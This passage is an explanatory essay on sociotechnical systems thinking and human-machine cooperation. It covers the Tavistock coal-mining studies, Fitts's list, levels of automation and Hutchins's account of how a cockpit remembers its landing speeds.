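# Human-machine cooperation in sociotechnical systems thinking

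## What a sociotechnical system is, and the older idea it opposed

Sociotechnical systems thinking is an approach to the study and design of work. Its practitioners treat people, their organisation and their technology as one system with a common task, and look for the causes of success and failure in how these parts fit together. It grew out of research at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, including Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth's 1951 study of British coal mining. Researchers have since applied it to offices, cockpits and control rooms, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work concerns human-machine cooperation, in which a person and a machine that can act by itself work on the same job.

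People, their organisation and their technology form a sociotechnical system when they share a task. Researchers usually divide the system into a social half and a technical half. Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, put people's skills, attitudes and needs in the social half, along with roles, culture and how an organisation makes decisions and distributes rewards. They put tools, physical infrastructure and processes in the technical half. Both halves operate within an environment, an idea that Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, trace to Ludwig von Bertalanffy's theory of open systems, which exchange things with their surroundings and change as a result. A workplace can therefore start to fail when its surroundings change, even if no part of it has broken.

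In a hospital pharmacy with a dispensing robot, a doctor enters a prescription, a pharmacist checks it on a screen, the robot fetches the pack from storage, a technician bags it and a nurse carries it to the ward. If a patient receives tablets four times too strong, an engineer who examines only the robot finds nothing wrong, because it fetched the pack specified on the screen. An investigator who examines only the pharmacist finds a lapse of attention late in a shift. Someone who examines the whole pharmacy may find that technicians used to take packs off the shelf by hand and occasionally queried a strange dose. Nobody had written this check into their job, and it ended when the robot took over the shelves. They may also find that the manager, impressed by the robot's accuracy, had raised the number of prescriptions each pharmacist approves in an hour.

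The three investigators chose different units of analysis. The unit of analysis is the thing whose behaviour an investigator wants to explain, which can be a person, a machine, or the whole that both form. The early Tavistock studies mostly took what Abbas and Michael call the primary work system, roughly a department or a crew with its equipment, though Trist also allowed for much larger units, up to a whole society. The choice determines in advance what can count as a cause. A larger unit is not always better. An engineer repairing a jammed gripper learns nothing from the hospital's staffing policy, and an investigator studying an entire health service may never examine the screen.

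Trist contrasted the new approach with the "old paradigm" it should replace, in a table that Abbas and Michael reproduce. Under the old paradigm, the worker is an extension of the machine and an expendable spare part. Managers cut jobs into the smallest possible pieces and control the work from outside, through supervisors and procedures. Under the new paradigm, people complement the machine, hold several broad skills and regulate their own work in groups. Its design principle is joint optimisation, which means designing the social and technical sides together because the best design for one alone can make the whole worse.

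### Two literatures with one name

Two bodies of research use the word "sociotechnical" in somewhat different senses. One covers work design and human factors. Work design is the Tavistock line of research on how to organise jobs and teams around a technology. Human factors is a branch of applied psychology whose researchers study how people perceive, decide and act when they use equipment, and advise engineers accordingly. The other is science and technology studies, in which sociologists and historians examine how interests, institutions and markets shape a technology and how the technology affects them in turn. *Theorizing about Socio-Technical Approaches to HCI*, a paper on human-computer interaction, gives a similar history, with organisational studies at the Tavistock on one side and writers on the "social shaping of technology" on the other.

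In the hospital pharmacy, a work-design researcher would ask who should check what once the robot arrives. A scholar of science and technology studies might ask why the manufacturer built a robot to fetch packs quickly rather than to query unusual doses, or whose definition of an error the hospital uses in its statistics.

Some writers try to combine the two senses. Sawyer and Jarrahi, in *Sociotechnical approaches to the study of Information Systems*, draw on both for a single premise, "the mutual constitution of people and technologies", meaning that each makes the other what it is. *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026), a review of theories of information systems, finds that the Tavistock researchers fall short of that standard: they recognised that the social and the technical depend on each other, but pictured them as two subsystems to be balanced, much as an engineer would. The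 criticism fits their vocabulary better than it fits everything they wrote. Abbas and Michael cite a 1982 paper from within the tradition, by William Pasmore and colleagues, which warned designers against holding the technology constant and expecting people to conform to it. Still, readers who meet "sociotechnical" in writing about AI have to work out which sense is meant. Xu and Gao, for instance, build on the Tavistock sense.

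Both literatures are in tension with a third, simpler idea, that a designer can list what people do well, list what machines do well, and assign tasks accordingly. Work-design researchers object that assigning the tasks changes the jobs. Researchers in science and technology studies object that what machines do well depends on what somebody chose to build. The idea came from human factors, and much of the later criticism came from within that field.

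### Fitts's list

Function allocation is the human factors term for deciding which tasks go to the human and which to the machine. Its founding document appeared in the same year as the coal-mining study. In the summer of 1950, ten American psychologists set out to plan research for the board developing the country's future air traffic control system. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). The report was itself a reaction against the older habit of selecting and training people to suit whatever equipment engineers had built. Its foreword endorses the principle that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines."

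The psychologists first described four roles a human controller might have in future: no role in a fully automatic system, monitor of an automatic system, performer of certain critical functions in a semi-automatic one, or main decision-maker with better displays and computers. They reasoned that choosing among these required knowing what humans and machines each do better, so they reviewed the available evidence. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. But when experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls. An automatic pilot would have responded much faster. The psychologists drew eleven statements from the comparison.

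| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals; applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and changing procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
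| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

De Winter and Dodou (2011) explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the list, read literally, yields a simple procedure: automate whatever the machine does better and leave everything else to the operator. The ten psychologists were more careful. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would one day build. They set aside economics, training and the upkeep of skills, while acknowledging that these also bear on the decision. They also argued at length that people make poor monitors, since long inactivity makes them inattentive and a controller who has not followed the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. They concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. Later designers adopted the list far more readily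 than they heeded this warning.

The list's most obvious problem is its age. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a textbook, calls it out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of its categories. In 2011, De Winter and Dodou accepted that computers were better at chess and face recognition, but thought highly automated systems would still need people for pattern perception, inductive reasoning and improvisation. That was reasonable then, but the AI systems of 2026 generalise from examples, change their approach when a first attempt fails and recall relevant facts from enormous stores of text, so people are still clearly better at very little in the left-hand column.

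A revised list would not meet the deeper objections, though. In 1963, for example, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that people and machines are not comparable in this way. To compare them, a designer must describe what the human does in a machine's terms. Once that description is exact enough, an engineer can build a machine to match it, and people are left with the work nobody has yet managed to describe. Fitts had noticed the same paradox a year earlier, and later called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading", as de Winter and Dodou report.

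The pharmacy shows a different weakness. Under Fitts's list, fetching packs would clearly go to the robot because the work is routine and repetitive. But the list would have no entry for the technician's habit of querying strange doses, which was a by-product of handling the packs and wasn't in any description of the job. When the robot took over the fetching, the dose checks were lost too, because nobody had thought to allocate them.

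De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list, and their defence deserves some weight. They judge it as a scientific theory, by criteria such as simplicity and fit with observation, and find that it describes rather well how engineers have automated routine work first and left diagnosis and planning to the operator. However, they grant that such a theory explains past decisions and does not guide new ones, so it would be of little help to the designer of the next pharmacy. They also raise a real difficulty for sociotechnical thinking, which is that the alternatives to the list, framed in terms of partnership and complementarity, seldom help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function.

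### The ten levels of automation

Fitts's list assigns each task to either the human or the machine. In 1978 two engineers, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, set out the possibilities in between. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody then knew how to build fully autonomous vehicles for such demanding work, so Sheridan and Verplank looked for ways to gain some of the benefits of automation while a person stayed in charge. They laid out ten ways a human and a computer might divide a decision. Most later writers use a shortened version that Sheridan published in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, and *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints it. Four of the ten levels, illustrated here with the pharmacy, are enough to give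 the idea.

| Level | Division of the decision | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help; the human decides and acts | The pharmacist reads the prescription and takes the pack from the shelf |
| 5 | The computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves | The robot proposes a pack and waits for the pharmacist's approval |
| 6 | The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The robot fetches the pack unless the pharmacist objects within ten seconds |
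| 10 | The computer decides and acts, and ignores the human | The robot dispenses with no pharmacist involved |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does not respond, though the machine's abilities can be the same at both. At level 5 a distracted pharmacist holds up the queue, whereas at level 6 the machine sends the medicine to the ward anyway. Fitts's list cannot be used to describe this difference, which helps to explain why the levels caught on.

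The levels of automation caught on more widely than their authors intended. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the aim was to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and the levels were never meant to guide design. The original table ran to three pages, with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, and its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues argue that later researchers overlooked these details and applied the scale to whole jobs and teams. They also doubt that the levels form a scale. A computer that only narrows the options to a few is ranked low, but if the human has no other way to learn what the options were, the computer has in effect made most of the decision. A veto also requires a person to watch while the machine works, which a sequence of separate steps does not show.

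Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed part of this in 2000 by splitting the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. The scheme is still in use. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research with AI, starts its account of delegation with this scheme and pairs it with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. A single scale from 1 to 10 doesn't allow for that, because more automation on it always means less human control.

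The upper half of the scale also describes a new kind of job. In what engineers call supervisory control, the machine does the task while a human sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The psychologists of 1951 had advised against such monitoring jobs.

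### What AI adds

The Tavistock researchers studied machines that behaved the same way from one shift to the next, and they designed the social side of work around them. AI systems differ in that, as Xu and Gao note, they have autonomy, can learn, and produce output that users can neither predict nor explain. People who work on such systems use the term alignment for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Defined this way, alignment is a property of the machine. AI safety research is the work of a community, formed since the early 2000s, that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, largely by technical means. Human oversight is the assigned human activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. Somebody has to do this job with a particular workload, screen and amount of time.

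The pharmacy robot worked as designed and a pharmacist was there to oversee it, but the patient still received the wrong tablets. What must people design when a human and a machine work together, and what must they examine when the work fails?

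## A coal face in Durham: one technology, two ways of organising the work

In the mid-1950s, researchers from the Tavistock Institute compared two groups of miners in north-west Durham who worked the same seam with the same cutting technology but organised themselves very differently. One group produced 50% more coal per man than the other. The researchers wanted to test, as decisively as a working mine allowed, whether the organisation of work has to fit its technology.

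### The longwall cycle and the 1951 study

British miners once dug coal by hand in small teams, each working a short stretch of face, the exposed wall of coal. Mechanised longwall mining replaced the short faces with long ones and spread the work over three shifts. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues describe this system in Durham, where a longwall unit, or panel, had two 80-yard faces, one on each side of a main tunnel. On the first shift, cuttermen undercut the coal with electric machines, scufflers cleared out the cut, and a driller prepared the face for explosives. On the second, fillers shovelled the broken coal onto a conveyor while propping up the roof, and hewers dug out the head of the main tunnel with pneumatic picks. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel roof supports forward, and stonemen extended the tunnels. The cycle began again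 a little further into the seam.

A shift that fell behind caused trouble for the next one. Pullers could not start on the conveyor until somebody had cleared the coal in front of it. The pit raised coal to the surface on only two of the three shifts, so there was little chance to catch up at night.

Talking About Organizations' podcast episode *Sociotechnical Systems* summarises the argument of Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth's 1951 paper on how such a system affected the miners. Under the old method, a small team worked close together and did every task itself, which created strong bonds. The longwall method spread the men along the face and across three shifts, so no person or team could see the whole job. Mining became more efficient, but morale suffered, groups fought and blamed one another, and resistance grew. Managers could no longer observe the whole operation either, and the collieries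 added layers of supervision.

Trist and Bamforth had also seen a possible remedy. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that Bamforth, a former miner, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men working a new seam in groups that swapped jobs and shifts with very little supervision. They had adapted practices from before mechanisation. The industry's divisional board did not want to draw attention to this, so it refused to let the research continue and objected to any mention of the groups in the 1951 paper. Board members said such groups might succeed on short faces but not on a longwall.

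### Fourteen groups and one team

Miners in Durham were soon working in a way the board had thought unworkable. According to McLennan, a research team sponsored by the government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research became interested in a new form of work organisation at a mine there early in 1955. The team chose two panels at neighbouring pits to compare.

On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups. Each group had one main task, usually on a single face or in a single tunnel, and its own paynote, a wage that its members shared. On the other panel, 41 men formed one group with one paynote, which they divided equally. They took joint responsibility for the whole cycle and drew up their own rota. The local name for this was composite working. Each man had several skills, and a shift that finished early went straight on to the next task in the cycle.

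On average, a man on the composite panel worked at 3.6 main tasks and with 5.5 groups, while a man on the conventional panel had one task and one group. The two panels' results also differed widely.

| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Output per manshift (one man working one shift) | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential, after allowing for haulage | 78% | 95% |
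| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks before the first lost cut (a cycle the men failed to complete) | 12 | 65 |
| Absence, all causes | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |

The conventional panel usually needed extra men to keep going even for its 12 weeks. The composite panel never did.

### How separate pay made work for the next group

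The colliery paid cuttermen by the yard, so they did not worry about leaving some coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers concentrated on their tonnage and took little care over how their roof supports would affect the pullers. The pullers, in turn, left old supports in the track of the cutting machine, which made the cuttermen's work harder.

Trist and colleagues found that men on the conventional panel spent 32 percent of their time on work that did nothing to advance the cycle. Only 7 percentage points of this was unavoidable. The other 25 came from work that one group had made for another. The share was highest for pullers, at 62 percent, partly because fillers left an average of 11 percent of the coal on the face and the pullers had to clear it first. On the composite panel, such extra work took up less than 1 percent of the men's time.

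The groups that inherited this work resented it but accepted it because the colliery paid them for it. Trist and colleagues thought the miners colluded in the arrangement largely without realising it. Fourteen groups were competing for one budget, and open competition would have damaged their solidarity against management. Being paid for the extra work let them avoid that conflict. The price list used to settle everyone's wages had 170 items, and the deputies, the first-line supervisors, spent much of their time arguing over it.

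The composite panel's list had seven items. The men received a fixed minimum that already covered any extra work, plus an output bonus that could make up 42 percent of their earnings, so they had nothing to gain from making work for one another.

Managers at the conventional pit had not noticed a problem and had recommended the panel to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation. When they saw the results, they did not believe the organisation of the team could be responsible. Some suggested that the faces were a special case because they were near the end of their life. Some months later, the researchers visited newer faces in the same seam and found that fillers were still leaving coal behind, though less of it and less often.

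### Adjusting for the coal and the haulage

The raw output figures overstate how well the composite panel performed relative to the conventional one. Its coal was thicker (26 inches against 21), though it also contained more stone (6 inches against 1½), and the haulage from the face was more reliable. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each panel could have produced at full efficiency. The composite panel produced 5.3 tons per manshift, or 95 percent of its estimated potential of 5.6 tons.

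They gave two figures for the conventional panel's output as a percentage of its potential. With no allowance for its poorer haulage, its output of 3.5 tons was 67 percent of potential, which implies a potential of about 5.2 tons. With a full allowance, the potential drops to 4.5 tons and the same output becomes 78 percent.

Which figure is fairer depends on why the haulage was bad. It was bad partly because the workings had outgrown the system originally installed. But managers also kept taking men off haulage maintenance to help faces that had fallen behind, which was a result of the conventional organisation. The 78 percent figure therefore probably overstates how well the conventional panel performed, and the 67 percent figure probably understates it.

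The composite panel did about 22 percent better relative to what its conditions allowed, even on the figure more favourable to the other panel. However, its higher potential accounts for 1.1 tons of the raw 1.8-ton difference between the panels, leaving 0.7 for everything else, including organisation. Trist was less careful looking back in 1981, when he gave the advantage as 25 percent over a face "similar in every respect" apart from its work organisation. The two also differed in coal and haulage.

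### Joint optimisation and responsible autonomy

Under the conventional arrangement, the machinery and the three-shift timetable made the groups dependent on one another, but pay and job boundaries gave them reasons to ignore this. Cutting the most yards in a shift is a different goal from getting the most coal out of the panel in a week, because the state in which cuttermen leave the face determines how hard the fillers' job will be. Each part of the arrangement is still easy to defend, since a man who only cuts coal should become good at it, piece rates reward effort, and a supervisor can check yards and tons.

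Trist and his co-workers concluded, in a passage that Abbas and Michael quote, that the best result for the whole tends to require less than the best for each part. This is the case for joint optimisation. Composite miners sometimes worked this way. The fillers extended a small lead left by the cuttermen but only maintained a large one, since a panel too far ahead could disrupt the rest of the seam.

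Responsible autonomy was the Tavistock term for a group regulating its own work and answering for the whole task. Conventional groups had some freedom in how they did their jobs, as their carelessness showed, but they were not responsible for the consequences. The composite team had that responsibility and the means to act on it. When the cycle fell behind, its men worked faster or did the most urgent tasks first. Under the conventional system, only managers could send for more men, and a group that finished early could not help with the next task because it belonged to someone else.

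Trist explains this with a distinction borrowed from his colleague Fred Emery. An organisation can protect itself against trouble through "redundancy of parts", keeping spare people who each do one thing, or through "redundancy of functions", teaching each person to do several things. The composite team relied on redundancy of functions.

It also changed the managers' jobs. Several deputies felt at first that their jobs had disappeared, though most then turned to safety and to making sure the panel had what it needed. One of the three overmen, the officials above the deputies, was no longer needed. The colliery manager remarked, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit." Management and the union had negotiated for a year to reach this arrangement.

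### Two composite panels in one pit

The two pits differed in pay as well as organisation, so comparing them could not separate the effects of pay from those of organisation. Trist and colleagues therefore compared the composite panel, No. 2 Panel, with its neighbour, No. 1 Panel. The two panels shared a seam, a pit, a pay agreement, equipment and haulage, and their men had similar experience. Both teams chose their own members and divided their pay equally.

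The teams had developed different habits, though. Men on No. 1 Panel tended to keep to one main task and one workplace, with a separate team for each face. On No. 2 Panel, two groups of 20 exchanged shifts every fortnight, and any qualified man could take any place.

No. 2 Panel consistently extracted 2 to 3 percent more of the available coal, a small difference of 20 to 30 tons a week. The effect on absence was clearer, especially in about the last five months, when the seam became thinner and stonier and each filler had to shift 17.5 tons of coal and stone a day. One-day absences doubled on No. 1 Panel but hardly changed on No. 2.

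The researchers traced this to how each team dealt with delays. Men on No. 1 Panel tried to clear any backlog within the shift that inherited it, because they did not want to leave it to their workmates. Men on No. 2 Panel had worked all three shifts and knew what each could manage, so they took two or three shifts to catch up. They also put their most experienced men on cutting, pulling and stretches of bad roof when conditions got worse. Unlike the groups on the conventional panel, the men on No. 1 Panel were considerate of their workmates, but they wore themselves out, evidently because they lacked a sensible way of spreading the load.

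Pay cannot explain this difference, since both panels had the same agreement. But the panels were not fully independent. Trist, Higgin and colleagues report that 16 of the 20 men who began on one face of No. 1 Panel had already worked as substitutes on No. 2. These men knew something of its system and started with a planned rotation of their own. This probably made the panels more alike and hid part of the difference. Self-selection is harder to dismiss, because men who coped well with change may have preferred to work together.

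### How much the comparisons prove

Trist and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared only one conventional face with one composite face. They thought this was enough to establish the direction of the effect but not its size, and they expected the better conventional faces to outperform the worse composite ones. Their assessment seems about right for output, but the comparison probably overstates the effect on absence. The two panels were in different pits, and absence across the composite panel's whole pit averaged 12 percent, well below the conventional panel's 20 percent, so some of the difference may reflect the pits rather than the teams.

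Pay is the more difficult problem. A sceptic could say that the conventional colliery was paying men to make work for one another and only had to stop. The comparison between the two pits doesn't rule this out. The comparison within one pit shows that organisation matters when pay is the same, but the gain in output there was far smaller. So the Durham evidence doesn't show how much of the composite panel's lead came from shared work and how much from shared wages.

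Trist's history gives some reason to think that self-regulating groups and shared pay are hard to separate in practice. In the East Midlands, groups of 20 to 25 men had run a new system of continuous mining with high output, all on the same day wage. The regional union then negotiated special pay for operators of new equipment, and bonuses for other classes of worker followed. The groups broke up, and within a year or two the conventional system was back. This suggests that self-regulating groups need shared pay to survive, but it is weaker evidence about how much the groups add to the effect of shared pay.

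Later writers on the industry have put more emphasis on power. In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray argue that British miners' groups kept much of their autonomy despite changes in payment and new machinery, which the two writers regard as attacks by management. The groups finally lost it when full automation brought surveillance systems that let managers see how the men worked. If so, mechanisation alone did less damage to the old groups than the 1951 paper implied. In another paper with the same title, Wray argues that the balance of power at work determines who defines what group working means.

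Trist's own account supports much of this. He says the divisional board feared it would lose control if groups became autonomous. After a similar experiment succeeded at a textile mill in Ahmedabad, India, a union leader told him that other mill owners had not copied it because they did not want to share power. Trist also suggested that opponents of the mining experiments acted out of unconscious envy, but that is hard to test, and the simpler explanation seems sufficient.

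The National Coal Board, which ran the industry, did not dispute the Durham results, but it was busy closing uneconomic pits and did not adopt composite working. In the 1970s, researchers tried autonomous groups in an American mine and, by Trist's account, improved both productivity and safety. Their attempt to extend the system to the whole mine failed. Miners outside the experiment resented the privileges of those in it, and the dispute split the union.

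### Cooperation around a machine

Men steered the electric cutters in Durham and made all the choices, so the whole panel would have ranked at the bottom of the ten levels of automation. The cooperation that Trist and colleagues studied was between people who used the same equipment.

The Tavistock researchers divided a system into a social half and a technical half. A robot that decides what to do next fits poorly into either. The paper *Advancing sociotechnical systems theory* keeps that division but proposes new principles for designing human-robot teams.

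The composite team's methods would be difficult to extend to such a machine. Equal pay gave a cutterman a reason to care about the filler's job, but a machine isn't paid. Working each shift in rotation helped the men learn what it could manage. The designer would have to find another way to make the machine take account of the next worker.

Automation was meanwhile changing people's work. When Tavistock researchers later studied chemical plants and power stations, around 1960, they found that workers no longer handled the material. They monitored the process, interpreted what was happening and made adjustments to keep it steady, usually in cooperation with others. Trist notes that this called for perceptual and conceptual skills more than physical ones.

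## An airliner cockpit: how people and instruments remember together

Airline pilots, like the plant operators of the 1960s, spend much of their time reading instruments and keeping a process steady. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, examined a small task that crews perform before every landing. Hutchins held a commercial pilot's certificate and had observed more than 100 flights from airline cockpits. He analyzed both pilots and their instruments as a single system and asked how that system remembers a number. His answer illustrates distributed cognition, the view that a system of people and instruments, and not only an individual mind, can remember, compute and decide.

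### Why the crew needs the numbers

An airliner's wing is designed for fast flight and cannot hold the aircraft up at low speed. To slow down for landing, the crew enlarges the wing by extending slats from the front and flaps from the back. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the aircraft is too close to a stall, in which the wing stops producing enough lift. Extending everything early would avoid this danger, but fast air strains the flaps, so the procedure in the manuals is to wait until the aircraft is near the minimum speed for its current setting. The crew also needs a landing speed that is slow enough for the runway but fast enough to climb away if the landing fails.

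All these speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew has to work them out again for each landing. One pilot flies while the other, whom Hutchins calls the pilot not flying, talks to air traffic control, operates the aircraft's systems and reads the checklists. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the mid-sized jet in his example, the pilot not flying also prepares the speeds, and Hutchins never saw a crew fail to do this.

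### From 121,600 pounds to 128 knots

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot not flying reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's illustration, it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot then opens a booklet, which has a card for every 2,000 pounds, to the card for 122,000. Each card lists the speeds for its weight, so nobody has to calculate them. The 122,000-pound card lists 128 knots for a landing with the flaps at 40 degrees.

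The pilot leaves the booklet open where both pilots can see it. The open page records the speeds and an earlier decision about the weight. The fuel panel is a few inches above it, so either pilot can compare the weight on the page with the weight on the panel at any time.

The pilots then turn the speeds into positions on their airspeed dials. Each pilot has a round dial with four sliding markers on its rim, called speed bugs. The pilot not flying sets them at 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots and announces the speeds. The pilot flying sets the second dial to match and repeats the values, which gives the other pilot a chance to hear a mistake. Spoken numbers leave no record, but the card remains as a backup, and the pilot flying can also look across at the other dial.

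As the aircraft slows, the needle approaches one marker after another. The pilot flying calls for the next flap setting, and the pilot not flying checks that the speed is right for it before moving the handle. Hutchins thinks airlines probably divided the job this way so that the pilot flying could keep both hands on the controls. This division also means a second person checks every change.

On final approach, a checklist item requires both pilots to compare their markers with each other's and with the card, and to confirm aloud that they have. In Hutchins's example of a full reply, the captain says "one twenty seven" although the card shows 128. This is presumably an error in the paper, and a first officer looking at the card would have caught the mismatch.

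At 500 feet, the pilot not flying calls out the height, the speed relative to the target and the rate of descent. "Plus four" means four knots above the target, so 132 if the target is 128. Another marker inside the dial, the orange "salmon bug", shows the target. Its base covers about ten knots of the scale, so if the needle points anywhere on it, the speed is within five knots of the target and nobody needs to subtract. Pilots discovered this use for themselves. An engineer who had written the specifications for a Boeing airspeed dial told Hutchins that they didn't even include the width of the base.

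The checks are not fully independent, because both dials and the spoken values come from the same card. Comparing them reveals copying errors, such as two digits in the wrong order, which Hutchins considers probably the most frequent kind. If the fuel panel showed the wrong weight, the values would still match, and the crew would depend on one of the pilots finding 128 knots odd for that flight. Hutchins describes his account as somewhat stylised. It shows that the crew has opportunities to catch mistakes, but it gives no figures for how often each check does so.

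### Outside the heads first

Hutchins describes the task three times. He first gives the procedure as a pilot might explain it. He then describes only the representations an observer can see or hear: the weight display, the card, the markers and the spoken words. He asks last what the pilots have to do in their own minds.

The order matters because psychologists can only infer what happens inside a person, but much of a cockpit's information is in plain view. Once an observer has traced that information, the demands on the pilots become fairly specific. They must hold a speed such as 128 in mind for the moment it takes to get from card to dial, rather than for half an hour. They must also find it on a scale where some marks have no number, and know which flap setting goes with each marker.

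This is why Hutchins objects to calling the markers a memory aid, because they don't improve a pilot's memory. They let the pilot check whether a needle is close to a marker, which is a different and easier task than recalling one number, reading another and comparing the two. The pilots may well remember the speeds too, but the cockpit's memory doesn't depend on that, and it has different strengths and weaknesses. A marker stays in place through interruptions that would make a person forget a number, but it also stays in place if it was set to the wrong speed.

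Hutchins had developed this approach on US Navy ships in the 1980s. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, summarises how a team of about five worked out a ship's position every few minutes near land. Two sailors each sighted a landmark and reported its direction by telephone. A third wrote the directions in a log, and a fourth drew them as lines on the chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. Each person's step was trivial, and together the steps produced the position.

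### The principles

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) turned this work into a general approach in *Distributed Cognition*. Under this approach, investigators treat all the elements that work together in a cognitive process as part of it, wherever they are. They also expect to find mechanisms other than handling symbols inside a head, since sliding a marker along a dial can be part of remembering.

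In this view, a process can spread across the members of a group, between people and objects, and through time, when earlier work changes what later work consists of. The landing speeds do all of this. Hollan and colleagues add four working principles:

- People set up structure in their surroundings and coordinate with it.
- Staying coordinated takes effort.
- People shift mental effort onto their surroundings whenever that is practical.
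- Social organisation offers better ways to balance the mental load.

Hollan and colleagues study people at work through cognitive ethnography, which is close observation by researchers who know the trade well enough to understand what they see. They find habits that are not in any manual, such as pilots putting the test pattern on the weather radar to remind themselves that a fuel transfer is under way. They accept that observation alone often cannot establish how a practice works, and they recommend following it with experiments.

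### If a flight computer set the speeds

The hospital pharmacy's robot ended a check that nobody had written down. Suppose a flight computer now takes the weight from the fuel system, calculates the speeds and places the markers on both pilots' displays. Much of this was feasible in 1995, when some crews could already look up the speeds on a computer page.

| Possible error | With cards and two pilots | With the computer |
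|---|---|---|
| A slip in copying a speed | Read-back; comparison of dials and card | Hardly arises |
| Speeds for the wrong weight | Card weight against the fuel panel | The computer can reject an implausible weight; pilots can check only if it displays the weight it used |
| Different speeds on the two dials | Reveals that one pilot made a mistake | Seldom arises, and agreement proves little because both come from one calculation |
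| A faulty calculation | Printed tables; a pilot's sense of what is normal | A second computer; a pilot's sense of what is normal, with less practice behind it |

The computer would probably be more accurate on most flights, since it removes the most common mistake. The losses would matter when an earlier step had gone wrong. Hutchins explains in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, a report for NASA, that detecting an error requires comparing two or more representations of the same thing. Two displays fed by the same calculation are closer to one representation than two.

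Automation can also hide what a colleague is doing. Captains told another researcher, Earl Wiener, that they had trouble supervising first officers' entries in the flight computer because each pilot's keypad and screen were hard to see from the other seat. If the pilot on the radio doesn't answer an instruction, the other pilot notices, because both know that an answer is due. Researchers on cooperation consider such shared expectations part of a "common frame of reference". A computer that sets the speeds silently gives the pilots no similar cue.

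Airlines can restore some checks. One major airline required a pilot who set a new target altitude to announce it and keep pointing at the display until the other pilot had read it aloud. By Hutchins's count, this raised the number of opportunities to detect an error from four to eight. A crew with a speed-setting computer could similarly compare the computer's result with the printed table, but they would have to keep doing so for years even though the computer was nearly always right.

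Manufacturers' replacement of the round airspeed dial with a digital tape gives some support to these worries. The tape shows the speed accurately as a number on a moving strip, but it looks much the same at any speed and usually leaves out the limits of the safe range. So pilots have to read the tape, whereas they could take in the dial at a glance. According to Hutchins, many pilots were uncomfortable with the tape but could not explain why, and at least one fatal accident had been linked to a loss of speed awareness with such a tape. Boeing later put a digital copy of the old dial in the 737-700. Hollan and colleagues took this as a sign that designers still had not worked out which features of the dial pilots needed.

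Hutchins concluded that automation should generally not make decisions for pilots, but should display the options so that important differences are easy to see. The landing-speed example doesn't justify so broad a conclusion, because looking up a number in a table involves little judgement. A computer could do it safely if the crew could see the weight it had used.

### Does a cockpit think?

Some philosophers deny that instruments can take part in thinking. They mainly object to the "extended mind" of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if that person reliably consults it. Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that cognition must involve "intrinsic, non-derived content". On their view, the printed figure 128 means a speed only because people read it that way, whereas a pilot's thought of 128 knots has its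 meaning without a reader.

Adams and Aizawa also accuse their opponents of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that an object is part of a thinking process because it interacts closely with one. As Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, they grant that cognition outside the head is logically possible but deny that it actually occurs. Blomberg notes that, on their view, Hutchins has a theory of "naturally occurring computation" and has mislabelled it.

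Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, replies that distributed cognition is a perspective on all cognition, which assumes no centre and makes no empirical claim that an experiment could refute. The extended mind, by contrast, is a testable hypothesis about certain cases, with a person at the centre.

This answers the objection, but a perspective that nothing can refute has to be justified by its usefulness. It is also hard to reconcile with Hutchins's earlier position. As Blomberg points out, Hutchins argued in his 1995 book on ship navigation that words like "remembering" apply literally to such systems, and he attributed perception and even confirmation bias to the navigation team.

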